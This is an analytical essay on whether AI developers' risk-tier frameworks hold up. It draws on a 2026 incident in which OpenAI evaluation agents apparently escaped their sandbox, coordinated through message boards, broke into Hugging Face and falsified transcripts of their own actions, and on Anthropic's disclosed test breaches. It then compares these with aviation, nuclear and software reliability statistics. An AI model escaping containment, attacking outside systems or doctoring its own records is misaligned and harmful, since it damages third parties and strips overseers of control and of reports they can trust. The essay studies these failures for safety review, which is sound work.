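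OpenAI also had programs that monitored a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These programs covered many training runs and most internal coding, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

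Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to another failure. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or see its significance |
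| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that the agents had gained control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents reached the internet again, built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the break-in |
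| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 to 21 | An alert exposed agents inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, connected them to the break-in and disclosed its role |

### What the incident refutes

The safeguard claim clearly failed. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, which was the main protection in these evaluations. The agents got out of it in June, and again two days after OpenAI had finished its repairs.

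The incident is no evidence against the protections that OpenAI puts on its public products, because they were off at the time. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

Even if each agent becomes a hundred times less likely to try to break out, it may still be likely that at least one will try. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of trying, about 200 will. If the chance falls to 0.01%, about two will try on average, and the chance that at least one does is still 86%. In July, one agent's message board was enough to draw in hundreds of others, so stopping most of the agents might not have stopped the attack.

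OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But while investigating, OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to spot the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If it replayed the incident with the improved monitor, the result is weak evidence by Mayo's standard, because a monitor that works badly on new incidents could still have passed.

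A fairer test of OpenAI's new monitoring came in September, when another model in training reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This suggests that the monitoring works, although it is only one case. OpenAI's containment had also failed again, this time because of a configuration error.

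The coverage claim concerns only severe harm, and it survives in that narrow form because nothing in the reviews suggests deaths or losses anywhere near $1 billion. But OpenAI's scheme also relied on a broader version of the claim. For High models, the Preparedness Framework's rules on misuse and misbehaviour apply only before outside release or large-scale internal use. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. This makes sense only if a High model can't do much damage to outsiders while OpenAI is still testing it, and the incident clearly showed that it can.

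OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, which includes testing, as a separate stage from internal deployment, when employees use a model for practical work. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to read its rules as covering the incident. It might still argue that they did, since tens of thousands of agents sounds like large-scale internal use. In that case, the scheme would be sound and staff would have failed to apply it.

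One critic had identified part of this weakness before the incident. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the framework's plans for safeguards against misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) inadequate. It also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cyber. The commentary did not predict this incident, but it is useful evidence because its criticisms were not made in hindsight.

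It is harder to say whether the models were in the wrong tier. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. The agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems without anyone directing them, and OpenAI describes the incident as a successful attack on "hardened production environments". According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold.

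The case for reclassifying GPT-5.6 Sol is weak, because agents running on it played a smaller part and partly reproduced what others had discovered. The case is stronger for the internal model, though OpenAI could argue that the attack took hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries, whereas the tiers describe what one model can do. The definition of Critical doesn't say how many copies may work together, so a developer that tests copies in isolation could correctly find that each is below the Critical threshold while running a group that is above it.

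If the internal model did belong below Critical, then a model below that threshold broke into another company without the protections OpenAI requires when developing Critical models. That suggests the threshold was too high. OpenAI can answer that the threshold exists to prevent severe harm, and no severe harm occurred. The incident therefore only arguably refutes the claim that the threshold is set correctly. It refutes the claim that the model was placed in the right tier only if OpenAI had privately placed it at High and the attack meets the definition of Critical.

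The incident hardly tests the ordering claim, because no model in a higher tier was running under the same conditions. But it raises doubt about sorting models by ability alone, because the two models were of similar scale and the one OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent did far more damage. A model's tendency to keep going when it should stop may matter as much as how well it can attack.

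### Fixes that don't name an error

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI said it would involve outside organisations in the revision.

OpenAI was ambiguous about how much the incident influenced its new safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made its work on safeguards more urgent. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

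OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it moves a threshold or extends the tiers to testing. In the meantime, OpenAI has started requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and it has introduced safety cases. It also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

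Each change suggests that some earlier judgment was wrong. The pairings below are inferences, since OpenAI does not set out its changes this way.

| Change since July | Earlier judgment it puts in doubt | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors the chain of thought in all training and evaluations with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | A model below Critical doesn't need this monitoring while OpenAI is testing it | Threshold |
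| Several independent barriers separate risky workloads from the internet | One well-tested sandbox will contain a model | Safeguard |
| OpenAI checks alignment in models that it will never release | A model can't do much harm if only researchers use it | Coverage |
| New rules state who can stop a run, and responders should pause it if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | On-call staff will recognise a dangerous run and stop it | Safeguard |

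The monitoring rule is the most revealing. GPT-5.6 Sol is a High model, one tier below Critical, and OpenAI now requires a protection during development that it did not previously require at that tier. In effect, it has lowered the threshold for this protection without saying that the old threshold was too high. The Next Web puts the new system's extra computing cost at about 20%, so OpenAI must now think the risk from testing such models justifies a substantial expense.

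A company that has just had a serious breach should tighten everything it can without waiting to work out which belief was false. But a list of fixes leaves later readers unable to tell an improvement from a rescue in Lakatos's sense. If OpenAI said "we wrongly believed that High models were safe to test in a single sandbox", people could ask where else it had relied on that belief, for instance in biology tests, where agents may also have tools and impossible tasks.

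### Anthropic's disclosures

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that three of its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Anthropic found the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, a log of known incidents would have included none of these breaches, so anyone who took the empty log as evidence of good containment would have been misled.

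Anthropic described the evaluations as misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's sandbox was mostly set up as intended and the agents defeated it by finding flaws that nobody knew about. A safeguard claim assumes both that a properly configured sandbox will hold and that staff will configure it correctly every time. If Anthropic's barriers were not in place, its incidents count against the second assumption but provide little evidence about the first. A stronger sandbox would fix only the kind of failure that OpenAI had.

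The incidents are harder to dismiss as freak events because they happened at two companies. The companies had different staff and software, but both had assumed that testing was contained, and both were wrong within a few months.

Anthropic's other case concerned misuse by people. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers.

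Anthropic's policy at the time, version 2.2, had capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations only as an area that needed further investigation. Because there was no cyber tier or threshold, no one could say that Claude was in the wrong tier or that the threshold was too high.

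The campaign showed that skilled attackers were already using Claude for something that Anthropic's thresholds left out, but it did not refute the coverage claim, because Anthropic reported no catastrophic damage. It is also unclear how much Claude added, since a state-sponsored group could presumably have hired more hackers. To settle the matter, a review would have to estimate how many of the 30 organisations the group could have attacked without Claude, and assess whether a similar campaign against hospitals or power companies could cause catastrophic harm. If it could, Anthropic would need either a cyber threshold or a reason to think that its other safeguards were enough.

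### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a much clearer example of a review that found a false assumption behind a risk tier. US regulators classify aircraft failures by severity and require more severe failures to be rarer. A "major" failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the plane, should happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it.

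The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem using their ordinary controls and an existing emergency procedure. Because the failure was classed as only "major", MCAS could depend on a single sensor.

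The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the assumption that pilots will recover when MCAS misfires. If it misfires once in 100,000 flight hours and a crash is permitted only once in a billion, pilots can fail to recover from at most one misfire in 10,000. If they fail in one case in ten, there will be a crash every million hours on average, a thousand times the permitted rate.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 157 people died. Both crews had to deal with several alarms while handling the plane's movements, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

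The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption about pilots' responses in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). It found that Boeing had tested these responses in a simulator, but had simulated only the unwanted nose-down movement and not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that the failure would set off. Those alarms made the assumption false, and the test supported it only because it left them out.

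As with most accidents, the Lion Air crash had other possible explanations. For example, a repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's sensor, and a different crew had landed the same plane safely the day before despite the same fault. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report. The first was that assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. The safe landing didn't show that those assumptions were right, because Boeing needed pilots to recover nearly every time.

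Boeing's placement of the failure depended on a safeguard claim about pilots, so the placement was wrong once that claim proved false. AI developers can make the same mistake if they put a model in a low tier partly because they expect someone to notice when it misbehaves. OpenAI's responders noticed the misbehavior on June 27, but the evaluation continued.

Between the two crashes, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a chance to correct the classification. After the first, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and Boeing began work on a software fix. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying for three more months, and safety depended on pilots responding correctly, even though the first crash had put that assumption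 in doubt.

The decision to resume cyber evaluations on July 7 was similar in that OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about but was still relying on the sandbox to hold. OpenAI had less reason to stop than the FAA, since nobody had died, but pausing an evaluation also costs far less than grounding a fleet of planes.

The NTSB's review of the 737 MAX found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without accounting for the effect of multiple alarms. Because other aircraft designs could rest on the same assumption, the NTSB recommended that the FAA have manufacturers check them for it. If investigators had blamed only MCAS, Boeing could have repaired it and left the assumption in place elsewhere.

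### Knowing how it turned out

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using a passage about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Fischhoff told other readers of the same passage that the British had won, and they put the chance at 57%.

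Experts also judge decisions more harshly when they turn out badly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed case histories that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the injury was permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers could judge the staff who let OpenAI's run continue on June 27 more harshly for the same reason. Their decision looks bad now, but it may have resembled dozens of others that turned out fine.

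To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer needs to know how often similar alerts led to serious breaches. If stopping an evaluation costs $50,000 in lost work and would prevent a $20 million breach, stopping is worthwhile when more than one alert in 400 leads to such a breach. Given what the staff could have known, their decision to carry on was bad if the true rate was one in 50, but reasonable and unlucky if it was one in 5,000. Reviews tend to describe only the alerts that came before a disaster, so readers can't work out the rate.

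OpenAI says in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it says they "should have". The first statement could be true even if everyone acted sensibly, but the second is an admission of a mistake. A developer could test whether the June 27 alert was good enough to act on by mixing it with harmless old alerts and asking experienced responders who don't know about the incident which runs they would stop. It was good enough if most of them would stop the June 27 run and let most of the harmless ones continue.

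Records from before an incident are also valuable, because hindsight can't have changed them. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a US House committee's final 2020 report on the 737 MAX. That record is much better evidence that Boeing could have known about the danger than anything its engineers said after the crashes.

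Hindsight can distort a tier scheme. After a vivid incident, a developer may add expensive safeguards against an exact repeat and neglect dangers that are just as likely but haven't happened yet. The breach shows that agents can escape from a sandbox and attack another company, but a developer can't tell from the breach alone how often they would do so, or therefore how much to spend on preventing it.

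### Who writes the review

Boeing took part in the official investigations of the 737 MAX crashes, but government investigators wrote the reports. OpenAI wrote the main review of its own incident, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Two bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI also reviewed the response, but OpenAI decided what to publish.

In its own review, OpenAI disclosed the missing monitoring and the decision not to stop the June run, neither of which outsiders could easily have discovered. These admissions deserve more trust than the company's claims that the new safeguards would have worked, because they are damaging to the company.

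METR's independent report is long but narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. METR's researchers studied what the agents did and why, mostly between July 7 and 13, dates that OpenAI set. The report did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes.

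METR could establish that the agents knew they were exceeding their task and attacked anyway, but it was not asked to judge why OpenAI had left the monitoring off, whether the responders should have stopped the June run or what tier the internal model belonged in. Readers still depend on OpenAI to answer those questions, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing separately how it responds to such incidents.

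METR acknowledges other constraints on its review. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because the agents under investigation had tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

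METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and says this affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The worry is reasonable because OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and any reviewer who needs a company's permission would face the same problem.

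The question of who reviews OpenAI's judgments also arises inside the company. The Next Web stated that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which owned the framework, in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times had said the same, but that OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report and says the team remains. A review can lose the best witnesses to why a threshold was set where it was if the people who set it have left, but if they are still in charge, they will be judging their own work.

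An outside reviewer could avoid both problems by working from documents written before the incident. For the Hugging Face case, these would include the internal model's test results, any risk tier OpenAI had given it, the reasons for leaving it unmonitored, and the messages in which staff decided to let the June run continue.

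## Why catastrophic events are hard to test statistically

Reviews can explain past incidents, but safety frameworks mostly exist to prevent worse ones that have not happened. The only record available for those is a period in which none occurred.

Suppose a developer put a number on its threshold claim by saying that lower-tier models will cause a severe incident no more than once in 10,000 model-years. The number is hypothetical, but nuclear regulators do set such limits. The US goal is for accidents that damage a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

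### The rule of three

If severe incidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ per model-year, the chance of having none in *n* model-years is e^(−λ*n*). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* model-years without a catastrophic event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate per model is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be higher, but then a record with no events would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

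| Event-free model-years | 95% upper bound on the rate per model-year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 10 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the developer would therefore need about 30,000 event-free model-years. With 20 models in service at a time, that would take 1,500 years.

People often draw far stronger conclusions from clean safety records than the data support. In 2011, India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's nuclear plants impeccable after 335 reactor-years. By the time Raju wrote, the total was 394 reactor-years without a major accident. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the accident rate at about 1 in 130 reactor-years. Raju calculates that this record alone justifies only about 33% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years.

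The Rasmussen report, a 1975 US government study of reactor safety, made a similar mistake. It estimated that a reactor core would suffer damage once in 20,000 years, and called it significant that about 200 reactor-years had passed without a fuel-melting accident. Even if the true rate had been once in 1,000 years, twenty times the estimate, the chance of 200 reactor-years without an accident would have been 82%.

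Counting sessions instead of model-years produces bigger numbers but doesn't solve the problem. After a billion sessions without a severe incident, the upper bound is three incidents per billion sessions. If the developer expects ten billion sessions next year, that bound still allows 30 incidents.

The absence of catastrophes can't show that a scheme is too strict, because a hundred model-years without one would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million per model-year.

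### What one event shows

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 per model-year, the chance of at least one event within 100 model-years is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. The developer needs 30,000 model-years without an event to support its claim, but a single event in the first 100 would put the claim in serious doubt.

Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

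The probability that the developer's claim is true differs from the 1% chance of an early event because it also depends on how likely the event would be if the claim were false and how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% probability to a rate of 1 in 100. They can then use Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities after 100 model-years.

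| | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of no events in 100 model-years | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| Belief after no events | 96% | 4% |
| Chance of exactly one event in 100 model-years | 0.99% | 36.8% |
| Belief after exactly one event | 20% | 80% |

The beliefs in the right-hand column come from multiplying each prior belief by the chance of what happened, then dividing by the total:

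After no events: (0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 0.990) ≈ 0.04

After one event: (0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.80

The clean record shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7 in favour of the lower rate, while the single event shifts them by a factor of about 37 in favour of the higher one. After the event, the developer would need roughly 365 more event-free model-years to get back to the original 10%.

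The result also depends on which rates we compare. If the alternative is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, 100 model-years without an event lower the probability of that rate only from 10% to 9%. Someone who fears that the developer's estimate is off by a factor of ten therefore learns almost nothing from such a record, although a single event would still raise that probability from 10% to about 50%.

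### Nuclear power's record against its predictions

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate how often each component will fail, and combine the figures. In 1966, for example, General Electric reasoned that a reactor had three major subsystems, each of which would fail once in 100 years, so the chance of a catastrophic failure was one in a million per year. Multiplying the three probabilities this way is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

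Raju compared modern estimates of this kind with the historical record. The estimated rate of core damage was one in 10 million reactor-years for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India, about one in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and about one in 1.4 million for Areva's EPR. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years and eight reactors had suffered core damage, a rate of about one in 1,900 reactor-years.

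Raju started with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible before seeing the data, and calculated a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate was as low as the estimate for the EPR. As Raju acknowledges, the exact figure means little because it depends on a simple model with a constant rate. The question is whether any reasonable change to the model would make the industry's estimates plausible.

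Counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident, since the same tsunami caused all three, raises the probability to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With Fukushima still counted once, Raju let safety improve over time by up to a factor of 50, and the probability was still only 10⁻¹¹. To allow for differences between countries, Raju also supposed that French reactors were twice as safe as the world average, but this made almost no difference.

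Critics can also question the count. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed a list of accidents because no authoritative public record existed, and warns that the definition of an accident is fuzzy. Raju's eight accidents include one in France in 1969 in which 50 kilograms of fuel melted. But counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a single event at Fukushima still gives a rate of about one in 5,000.

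*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) objects that it is odd to speak of the frequency of core damage at a single reactor, since any one reactor will suffer it at most once. This is a good reason to be careful when interpreting the number for a single plant, but it does not explain why a whole fleet had so many more accidents than the estimates suggest.

A harder objection to answer is that the estimates are for new designs, while the accidents happened in older reactors. For Areva's figure to be right, an EPR would have to be about 740 times safer than the historical average. Raju allowed for an improvement of at most fiftyfold, so the tiny probabilities partly result from that limit. Someone with good reason to expect a 740-fold improvement could accept the whole accident record and still believe Areva's figure.

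But the old estimates were inaccurate too. At the Rasmussen report's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the world's reactors should have had 0.76 core-damage accidents by the end of 2012. They had six, counting Fukushima once, and the chance of six or more at that rate was about 1 in 7,000. The comparison is rough because the report was about American reactors, but it supports Raju's broader conclusion that these methods have produced rates much too low. Anyone using them for a new design should explain why they would work better there.

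AI developers could respond to every incident by saying that it involved an old model and that the new one is safer. If they do, they should have to say how much safer it is, and why.

Raju also looks at whether the industry acts as if it believes its figures. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. If accidents happened once in 10 million reactor-years, insuring a reactor against that amount should cost around 2,500 rupees a year. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, but Raju points out that even a much larger liability would be cheap to insure if accidents were that rare.

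### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation authorities have asked for even lower failure rates than nuclear regulators have. One requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

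It is hard to show that software meets a requirement for very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in one of every billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

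Engineers can try to shorten testing by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating from how quickly the software improves. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment. To reach the required reliability, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that each fix may introduce a new fault, so engineers need to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one.

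Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones.

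An experiment can therefore show that versions do not fail independently, but no feasible experiment can show that they are independent enough. Butler and Finelli conclude that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". For example, if the versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, 100 years of testing would have less than a 10% chance of revealing a joint failure.

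Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For someone who starts with no useful information, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To get the same odds for a billion hours, they would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing. Anyone who is confident after a much shorter test must have been confident beforehand, and needs a good reason for that.

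A company's good track record is some evidence that its next project will succeed, but limited evidence. If a method has worked on all *n* previous projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will work on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a 1-in-12 chance of failure. An AI developer's track record would be weaker evidence than this, because it may be only luck that a model has not caused a catastrophe.

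In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini reported that their main message still held. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed numerical limit. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect.

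Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with engineers who concluded that nobody should require failure probabilities that can't be demonstrated. Without probabilities, they argued, it is hard to argue about which safety practices give more assurance. They preferred to design the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. AI developers could likewise make a modest claim for each safeguard and test it, though they would also have to check whether the safeguards fail together.

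### Why the sums are harder for AI

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant, that events are independent, and that we know what counts as a model-year of exposure, all of which are questionable for AI.

**Models change quickly.** If a developer replaces a model after six months, it has only half a model-year of evidence, for which the upper bound is six severe incidents per model-year. The developer can combine several models' records, but must then assume something about how their risks compare.

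Suppose a developer has released ten models, each with ten event-free model-years. If all of them are equally risky, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 100 per model-year. If the risk doubles with each new model, most of the record comes from models much safer than the latest one, and the bound for the latest model is about 15 in 100.

**Users and safeguards change too.** Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on who uses it and what for. A year without incidents, when most users were students and programmers, is weak evidence of what will happen once criminal groups discover a model. Safeguards also change during a model's life. Because they lower the incident rate (see the section on incident logs), a clean record may be weak evidence of how safe the model is without them.

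Risk can be spread very unevenly over time. Hellman writes, in a chapter on the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, but only 0.13% of the time. AI may have similar periods, for example during a war or in the weeks after someone steals a powerful model. A record with no catastrophes leaves out much of the danger if it doesn't include such a period.

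Running more copies of a model adds little independent evidence of its safety if the same flaw would affect them all. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies for a year without a severe incident. Counting each copy as separate evidence would give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an incident per copy. But if the most likely cause of an incident is a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that would work on every copy, the developer has observed one year without such a jailbreak, however many copies it ran.

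The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju points out that if each had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would have been about one in 100 billion. Copies of an AI have even more in common than generators do, and they can influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did when hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face.

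**A few events can do most of the harm.** Losses from accidents often follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found this pattern in 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. Risk assessments had underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

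To see what this does to an incident log, suppose that each tenfold increase in losses makes an incident only five times rarer.

| Loss per incident | Expected number in ten years | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 20 | $2 billion |
| $1 billion | 4 | $4 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.8 | $8 billion |

There is a 45% chance that no $10 billion incident will happen in those ten years. If none does, an estimate of the average yearly loss based on the log would miss more than half of the expected harm. Counting the smaller incidents more carefully would not reveal the shortfall, unless the analyst also knew how quickly incidents become less frequent as losses grow.

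These problems mostly weaken the evidence from records with no severe incidents. A severe incident in the first 100 model-years would still be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 model-years. But if one jailbreak caused ten incidents, they should count as one event.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A developer that can't test a tiny risk by waiting may try to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. The probability we want is:

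P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, then the possibility of a flawed argument adds a risk of one in a million. This accounts for nearly all of the overall risk, which is about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

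A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may well be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction. Experts have also made large mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

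The same reasoning applies to the developer's claim of 1 in 10,000. Someone who is 90% confident in that rate, and sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 100, should expect about 1 event in 920 model-years. After 100 event-free model-years, the expected rate falls to about 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the developer's figure. Most of the expected harm comes from the small chance that the claim is badly wrong.

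Ord and colleagues argue that although a flawed argument can overestimate a risk, almost any correction to an estimate already close to zero will raise it. Flaws of this size hardly matter for moderate risks, where they might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. This limits how far the argument applies to AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, people who warn of disaster from AI give probabilities that are very far from tiny. The argument is more useful against a developer that claims the remaining risk is negligible.

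The result also depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate well. This chance could be small, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't by itself make the system dangerous. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk in the example is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but think that anyone who assumes it is very small should have to argue for that.

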